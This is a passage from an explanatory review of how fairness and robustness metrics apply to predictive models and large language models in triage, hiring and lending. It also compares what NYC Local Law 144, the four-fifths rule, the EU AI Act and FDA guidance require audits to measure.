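Ehyaei and colleagues tested the method on home-equity credit data by drawing 1,000 cases, training a model, and comparing the bound with the gap in the full dataset. Over 10,000 repetitions, the bound usually exceeded the true gap, so it can protect against an unlucky sample. But the full dataset came from the same source as the samples, so the experiment did not test whether the bound holds in a new place.

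Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, published in September, start from changes in the mix of groups and use them to define fairness. If a model selects 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and π is B's share of the population, then

overall selection rate = 80% − 40% × π

The overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the population changes from all A to all B. It stays constant only if the groups have equal selection rates, so demographic parity is equivalent to the overall rate staying constant as the mix of groups changes. Similarly, equal opportunity is equivalent to the overall true positive rate staying constant as the mix changes among people who have the outcome.

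Their training method also keeps the overall selection rate close to a chosen target. They trained it on income data from California and tested it on 11 other states, where it stayed closer to the target than competing methods did. The rate still varied somewhat, because the people within each racial group also differ between states. A steady selection rate helps an agency with a fixed budget, but it can be the wrong goal for a hospital. If a disease is more common in group A, a district with more people from A needs more treatment.

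### Correcting the mix of groups first

When the training data have the wrong mix of groups, a fairness method can get credit for an improvement that has nothing to do with fairness. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* shows this with US census data on income. Only 5% of the 1,000 training cases were women, compared with half of the test population:

| Training method | Accuracy on the test population |
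|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.8% |
| With a demographic parity penalty | 76.2% |
| Reweighted for the mix of groups, no penalty | 77.5% |

The penalty seems to add 1.4 points of accuracy over ordinary training, but the resulting model is 1.3 points less accurate than the reweighted one. The gain probably arose because the penalty indirectly gave women more influence on the model, which reweighting does directly.

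The method sets women's weight between their share of the training data and their share of the target population, because giving 50 women the influence of half the population would make the model depend heavily on a few people. In a simulation where those shares were 10% and 50%, the best weight was about 30%.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In another test on the same census data, again with 1,000 training cases but only 1% women, ordinary training was 82.3% accurate and reweighting 82.4%. It is hard to see why ordinary training would do so much better with fewer women. Comparing the model with a reweighted one is still a sensible precaution, and it takes little work if the developer knows the new population's mix of groups. But reweighting can't correct for changes within a group, such as the one that raised the error rate for women when the X-ray model moved from California to Boston.

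## How are these metrics applied to language models used in high-stakes decisions?

The models in the earlier sections each performed one task and usually produced a score. A *large language model*, such as GPT or Claude, writes text in reply to a written request called a *prompt*, and a hospital and an employer can use the same model for different decisions. It may recommend operating on a patient or rejecting a job applicant without giving a score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Outsiders rarely know what is in its training data, so they can't tell which test cases are external to it. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs.

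Many of the metrics still work if evaluators reduce the text to a yes-or-no decision:

| Metric | Does it work with yes-or-no answers? |
|---|---|
| Selection rate, demographic parity | Yes |
| Accuracy, equalised odds, predictive parity, worst-group accuracy | Yes, if the true outcomes are known |
| Net benefit | Yes, if someone decides how many false alarms a true positive is worth |
| AUROC, calibration within groups | No, they need scores or at least ordered levels |
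| Performance drop, effective robustness | Only if evaluators know what counts as original data |

The conflicts between fairness metrics also remain for language models, because Chouldechova's identity holds for any confusion matrix.

### Paired identity tests

In a *paired test*, the evaluator submits the same case twice, changing only the person's name, sex or race, and compares the answers. The test doesn't require a record of the true outcome. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* presents it as a direct test of counterfactual fairness that can't show why the model responded to the change. The test is narrower than full counterfactual fairness because it changes only the demographic label. Answers can also differ by chance, so the evaluator needs to know how often they change when the prompt stays the same.

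Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, applied the test to emergency care. They took 9,346 cases from a Boston hospital's records, added invented names, and made a second version of each case with the opposite sex and a new name. Five models rated the urgency of every case from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). With four different prompts, this produced 374,275 answers. These are the main results for the standard prompt, plus one column for a prompt that left out name, age and sex:

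| Model | Pairs with different ratings | The same, without name, age and sex | Female version less urgent, for each time the male version was | Demographic parity gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
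| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.2 points | 2.6 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.4 points | 2.5 points |

The parity gap compares the shares of women and men with a rating of 1 or 2. The calibration gap compares how often women and men with the same rating were later given a hospital bed. Every model stayed within the limits Young and Matthews set in advance, 5 points for parity and 3 for calibration. Yet DeepSeek rated the female version as less urgent than the male version in about 8% of pairs, and the reverse in about 4%. The parity gap misses most of these differences because it counts only those that cross the line between ratings 2 and 3, and differences in opposite directions cancel out.

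Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because more than 5% of pairs had different ratings, but the second column of figures casts doubt on this for three of the models. Without name, age and sex, the two versions of a case should be the same text, so any difference between their ratings is random. DeepSeek's ratings differed as often on those identical texts as on texts that differed in sex. The evidence of bias in DeepSeek is that its rating changes went equally in both directions (a ratio of 1.00) only after the identity details were removed. Gemini's ratings, by contrast, rarely differed on identical texts. In a separate check, it gave different ratings to only 2 of 499 repeated prompts.

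The gap was largest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the female version as less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version as less urgent in 10. The models rated short written summaries that left out the patient's appearance and behaviour, so the results don't show how the models would perform in a real emergency department. Young and Matthews also describe a larger study by Omar and colleagues, which gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic versions, and found widespread bias.

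### Hiring, and results on newer models

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) show in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a fairness finding can depend on which part of the output an evaluator examines. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and gave them to five older models, including GPT-4o-mini. Each model acted as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. The lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men. The written recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency.

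Much of this gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they gave both versions of 300 résumés the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in only four of eight combinations of model and role. The differences in the recommendations also came largely from the added adjectives. Real applicants might choose such words, so the full gap is still relevant to employers, but it doesn't measure how the models respond to sex alone.

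Newer models show much smaller differences, at least when only a name changes. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for white names (95% interval from 0.5 lower to 0.2 higher). Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any demographic difference in the rankings.

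A null result is convincing only if the test could have found a real bias. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added known disparities to the triage rankings. When they added a disparity of 0.50 places, the test estimated it at 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 places from zero. For lending and triage, the rankings do not rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study. The study also used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision.

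*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations and found no statistically significant differences by race or sex in 1,386 comparisons after correction. Differences in rated pain were less than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and the first part of the study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

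Other studies of recent models do find differences. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. Adding a race or sex to the prompt changed some of each model's recommendations, but the largest average shift was less than 6% of the distance between two categories, such as two grades of prognosis.

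The result of a bias test can reverse depending on how the evaluator signals the user's identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favourable legal advice than white users under some signals and less favourable advice under others. Names tended to produce little difference, while dialect and explicit labels often produced more. Small effects in name-only tests therefore don't rule out bias against people whose race is apparent from how they write. Buyers also can't easily use published tests to pick the least biased model. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten models and found that different tests generally ranked different models as worst.

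### When identity should change the answer

A paired test flags every change in a model's answer, including correct ones, such as a different estimate of breast cancer risk when the patient's sex changes. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) therefore calls any change in the answer "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserves "potential bias" for changes without a clinical justification. Race, income and housing shouldn't affect urgency unless they alter how ill the patient is or what staff know about the patient's history, but a recent hospital stay may well affect it.

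Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a test of whether models recognise such cases. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 rewarded a model for ignoring group differences. The new test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. For example, US law may require a shop that bans headwear to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. The test uses two metrics:

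- *Difference awareness*: among questions where the groups should differ, the share on which the model picks the right group.
- *Contextual awareness*: correct picks from those questions, divided by the same correct picks plus all the times the model picks a group when it should treat both alike.

Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group on 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 75%. Both metrics are necessary, because a model that picked a group on every question, and the right one whenever a distinction was called for, would score 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness.

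In late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 95% on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 75% on either of two new metrics, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias usually made its difference awareness worse. After being told this, some models denied that women were overrepresented in an occupation, even though they had correctly said so before.

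Four of the eight sets concern facts, such as the law or employment figures. The other four concern value judgments, such as whether to make special efforts to recruit Black teachers. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject the values behind these sets, so a low score on them can reflect a moral disagreement instead of a mistake.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the value-based sets to test ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model was asked to decide first whether the situation justified different treatment, and then to answer. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, but the first decision was often badly wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna judged different treatment justified on 97% of the recruitment questions, although according to the answer key it was justified on half. Some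 of the improvement may therefore come from models distinguishing between groups more often, whether or not the situation calls for it.

### Rewording and repeated answers

Evaluators who don't know a model's training distribution can still test robustness by changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. A *rewording test* keeps the facts of a case but changes how the prompt expresses them. The metric compares how often the answer changes after rewording with how often it changes when the same prompt is repeated.

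The reworded cases have to be otherwise comparable. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, new wording seemed to lower ratings for Black names by 0.32 points relative to white names, but the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the applications were the same, the effect was 0.01 points.

Changing the prompt can have a large effect on fairness results. When EQUITRIAGE asked for step-by-step reasoning, the share of pairs that received different ratings rose from 12.0% to 57.5% for DeepSeek. An instruction to ignore demographics raised it from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. However, step-by-step reasoning seemed to help in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, which found ten significant demographic differences in accuracy with a basic prompt and none with step-by-step reasoning. A hospital should therefore test the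 exact prompt it plans to use.

Some test sets are designed to find failures. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes 415 cases that vary the patient's identity or way of writing, or add a misleading suggestion. Physicians kept the existing cases most likely to expose inequity, so models would fail more often on this set than in ordinary use.

Repeating the same prompt shows how stable the answers are. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, seven of ten models gave the same rating in all five runs for every one of 352 patients, while one did so for only 4% of patients. Stability may also depend on the decision. In their pain study, Young and Matthews cite work on a clinical model whose action changed in 2% of repeats for decisions about intensive care and 18% for decisions about caution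 with controlled drugs.

A *worst-of-k* score summarizes this variation in one number. The evaluator scores k answers to each question, keeps the lowest score, and averages these lowest scores over all questions. Suppose two models each give safe answers 95% of the time. One always fails on the same 5% of questions, and the other has a 5% chance of failing each time it answers any question. With ten answers per question, the first model still scores 95%, but the second scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The score can fall as k grows, so results with different values of k aren't comparable.

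The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance dropped by a third in the worst case, even though the best models' average scores had doubled within a year.

### Evenness across a benchmark

A *benchmark* is a standard set of test questions, and a model's average score can hide a weak subject. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a measure called HARMONY of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains. It has three steps:

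1. Group the questions into subdomains. The main method clusters questions on which the model's predicted answers are similar, but evaluators can also use fixed subjects.
2. Give each subdomain a weight proportional to its size × exp(−((its accuracy − average accuracy)/b)²), where b reflects the typical spread between subdomains. Rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Calculate −(sum of weight × log weight)/log(number of subdomains).

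The result is 1 if all subdomains have the same size and accuracy, and it approaches 0 if one subdomain has nearly all the weight.

HARMONY varied widely across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed very similar questions from overrepresented subdomains, average accuracy changed little on benchmarks with high HARMONY but substantially on those with low HARMONY, including PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. A model's score on a low-HARMONY benchmark therefore depends heavily on which kinds of questions are most common in it.

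HARMONY is a poor safety check on its own, because b grows with the spread in accuracy across subdomains. With four equally large subdomains, HARMONY is 0.93 whether the accuracies are 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% or 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, although in the second case the model fails on most questions in one subdomain. Evaluators should also report the lowest subdomain accuracy.

### Error categories and graders

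Error analysis of free text needs an *error taxonomy*, a list of ways an answer can go wrong, such as missing an emergency, inventing a fact or failing to ask for vital information. Experts can build one by reading a sample of answers and grouping the faults. HealthBench uses criteria written by physicians and sorts its results into seven themes and five aspects of quality. A language model can also propose categories, but experts must check that the categories are distinct and medically important, just as they must check automatically discovered slices.

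Experts can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so evaluators often use another language model as a *grader*. The grader makes errors of its own:

measured error rate = true rate × share of errors caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers wrongly marked as errors

Suppose 5% of answers are harmful, and the grader catches 80% of them but also marks 10% of the harmless ones as harmful. The measured rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13.5%, and most of the answers it marks are harmless. If the grader wrongly marks 15% of harmless answers about patients in group B, the measured rate for B is 18.3%, nearly 5 points higher than for other patients, even though harmful answers are equally common for both. Hiding the patient's identity from the grader can prevent some of this difference. Evaluators can also have experts grade a random sample from each group to estimate the grader's two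 error rates, then solve the equation for the true rate.

Even a simple program that extracts a rating from a model's answer can make mistakes. When Gemini reasoned step by step in EQUITRIAGE, 93% of its recorded ratings were 1, the most urgent level, and agreement with the nurses' ratings fell almost to zero. Young and Matthews attribute this to the model, but the program could have produced the same figures by picking up the "1" from a numbered list of reasoning steps. Reading a few dozen of the answers would show which explanation is right.

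## What do required audits measure, and what do they miss?

Most of the tests researchers run on models are voluntary. Laws that make employers or developers test a model usually require much less. In US hiring, the required measurement is almost always a comparison of selection rates.

### The four-fifths rule

US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The agencies generally regard a ratio below four fifths (0.8) as evidence of *adverse impact*. A practice has an adverse impact if it puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it to.

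A small employer can easily fall below 0.8 by chance, so a significance test usually accompanies the ratio. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂)/√(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. Under this test, a result counts as adverse impact only if the ratio s₂/s₁ is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96, the usual 5% significance level. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.76 but z is only 1.7, so the result doesn't count. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z is 5.4 and it does.

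The rule is not the legal definition of discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a low ratio can still argue that its test serves a real business need. This part of the law may also change, because a 2025 executive order put liability for unintended discrimination under review.

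The ratio is easy to calculate because it doesn't require data on who would do the job well. But as with demographic parity, a tool can fail the test despite being accurate, or pass it despite choosing candidates poorly.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires this calculation every year. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

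The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law does not require the audit to cover age or disability, report error rates or test for statistical significance. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The resulting impact ratio can differ greatly from the one based on whom the employer selects. Suppose two equally large groups each have half their members above the median, but 15% of the first group and 5% of the second are in the top tenth. The audited impact ratio is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top tenth, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

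Small groups are hard to audit, whether their ratios are reported or left out. In the city's own worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and the difference in selection rates could easily be due to chance (z = 0.9). The city also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who run an auditing company, object in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that this excludes some of the people the law is supposed to protect. By their census figures, if applicants matched the city's population, an auditor could omit the ratios for both men and women of two or more races. They would drop the 2% rule and require recent data from New York.

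### Who publishes an audit, and what is in it?

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits for about 5% of them. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Companies decide for themselves whether their tool meets this definition, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. An employer with a poor audit result has a reason to decide that its tool doesn't, so the published audits probably show better results than the unpublished ones would.

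Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find over more than a year, 116 in total, from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because a complete audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 60% of audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

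Some audits could not have revealed anything about the tool. Employers without enough data of their own may use test data, and one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Most audits didn't identify the job.

Missing data were a bigger problem, since 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom b were selected, and x applicants are of unknown race, then

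b/(a + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (b + x)/(a + x)

Suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group. If the most selected group's rate is 50%, the reported ratio is 0.90. But if the race of another 50 applicants is unknown, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The calculation assumes that all the applicants of unknown race belong to whichever group is in question, which is very unlikely. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that these applicants had the same racial mix as the rest, the figure was 28%.

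The city did little to check any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. City officials had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department has accepted most of the review's recommendations, and in November WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect the department to enforce the law more aggressively, with more staff and money.

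### One vendor, 1,746 positions

The audits combine data in a flawed way, which better enforcement would not correct. In the city's worked example, a tool's vendor pools applicants from several employers, and the auditor calculates one set of ratios for all of them. Bommasani and colleagues show how much this pooling can hide.

They obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose models screen applicants by how they play a set of online games. The games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

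| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions with enough data to analyse | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 17.6% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| The same, corrected for multiple tests | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the row above | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

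The pooled rates pass easily, with a ratio of 0.90 (52.5/58.3). Yet 82 positions show adverse impact on Black applicants, even after a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions below 5%. More than a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to those 82 positions. Popular positions count more heavily in that figure, and they are also where the test has enough data to detect a disparity. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have advanced.

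An invented example with two positions shows how pooling hides this:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 400 of 500 (80%) | 480 of 600 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Analyst | 250 of 500 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.92 |

The warehouse job dilutes the disparity in the analyst job, especially because Black applicants apply more often for the warehouse job, which accepts most people. Disparities in opposite directions can cancel out completely. Bommasani and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Even grouping the real positions by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact. They argue that auditors should calculate the ratio for each position, as US guidelines already do for a single employer.

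The company had tried to prevent this. It had paid outside researchers to inspect seven of its models, and they confirmed that training constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation is that the applicants differed from the people whose data the company had used to balance the models. For a similar reason, some chest X-ray models with small gaps between groups at one hospital had large gaps elsewhere.

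About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and more than half of the positions had too few who did to analyse the results for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore think they have underestimated the number of people affected. They also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so the results justify an investigation but don't prove that any employer broke the law. Other vendors' tools, such as those that read résumés, may behave differently.

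The data also show that some applicants were not recommended for any position they applied to, a harm that no audit of one employer could find. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than they would have been if the decisions had been independent. Every model uses the same game results, so an applicant who does badly once may do badly everywhere for most of a year. In a simulation of wider job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, instead of the 10 they would have needed with independent decisions. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess over independent decisions in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which didn't share a single screening system.

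### Barcelona's employment agency

A model is only one part of a hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines seven stages of hiring through Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, from the employer's vacancy to the final choice. Agency staff turn the vacancy into search terms, enter them into TalentClue, a commercial platform, and pick a shortlist from the profiles it returns. The data contain about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

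Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |

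Below €15,000 there was no significant difference. Among people aged 46 to 55, women were shortlisted at 0.77 times the rate of men.

The dataset contained no candidates over 55, although people over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. An impact ratio can't reveal this, because a group with nobody in the pool has no selection rate. It is unclear whether the agency failed to reach them, the searches excluded them or somebody had removed them from the dataset.

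Galdón-Clavell's conclusion that an audit of the kind New York requires would have passed this system is too strong. It relies on a figure that compares registration with hiring, while most of the disparities are in shortlisting. In 2017, the overall shortlisting rate was about 18%, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points between men and women. If the two groups were about equally large, the impact ratio was roughly 0.7, so a simple audit of shortlisting would have failed the system that year. By 2022, the rate was about 9%, the gap was 1.3 points and the ratio was nearly 0.9. The result of a yearly audit can therefore depend on the year, even though nobody had recorded a deliberate change to the system.

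The audit couldn't establish which stage caused the gaps because the vendor did not disclose how its search ranks people, the agency kept no record of the search terms, and the data don't include candidates' qualifications. A quarter of the records also lack the candidate's gender. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring. Companies like hers can sell that service, but the change between 2017 and 2022 is a good reason to do it.

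### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers much more than hiring. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the people and places the system is meant for. Article 15 requires systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lives, and developers must state the accuracy metrics and results in the instructions.

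Neither article specifies a metric or sets a limit. One developer of a hiring tool could equalise selection rates and another could equalise true positive rates, and both could argue they had dealt with bias. Representative data also does not ensure equal error rates when groups differ in their case mix.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European standards bodies are still drafting the one on bias, prEN 18283. Developers who follow a finished standard can presume that they comply with the law only after the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal.

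Delays with the standards helped to postpone the duties themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the new dates:

- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing
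- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices
- 2 August 2030 for existing systems intended for public authorities

The duties do not apply to other Annex III systems already on the market by December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring tool indefinitely.

The amendment also makes it easier to check for bias. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which evaluators need to compare groups. The Act previously allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but the exception now extends to other AI systems and models. The use must be strictly necessary, and developers must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would work. They must also limit access and delete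 the data promptly. The amendment does not require these checks, so developers of systems outside the high-risk category can still skip them.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Most of its expectations are in guidance, which doesn't bind manufacturers, but its reviewers can ask for missing evidence before they clear a device.

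In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, test data should be independent of the training data, and developers should consider whether the two share patients, equipment or sites. Tests should cover important subgroups and realistic clinical conditions, and the model should be monitored once it is in use. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommended that manufacturers also report performance for groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age and race, and encouraged them to plan how they would detect a decline in performance after release.

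These recommendations address a hospital's questions better than the hiring rules do, because they cover errors as well as selection. But they set no general limit on the gap between groups, and a model that works at several test sites may still fail at the next one.

### The four regimes compared

None of these regimes explicitly requires a search for failures that nobody has named in advance, such as one model's tendency to miss collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain.

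| | Fairness | Robustness | Error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US four-fifths rule | Ratio of selection rates by sex, race and ethnic group | No test on other data | None, though an employer may have to justify a test with adverse impact |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Published impact ratios by sex, race and both combined, with no minimum | A new audit each year, which may use other employers' data | None |
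| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Examine data for bias and reduce it, with no fixed metric | Appropriate and consistent performance throughout the system's life | Instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy |
| FDA guidance on medical devices | Results for important subgroups, with no fixed limit on gaps | Independent test data and monitoring in use | Analysis of risks, and legally required reports of deaths and serious injuries |
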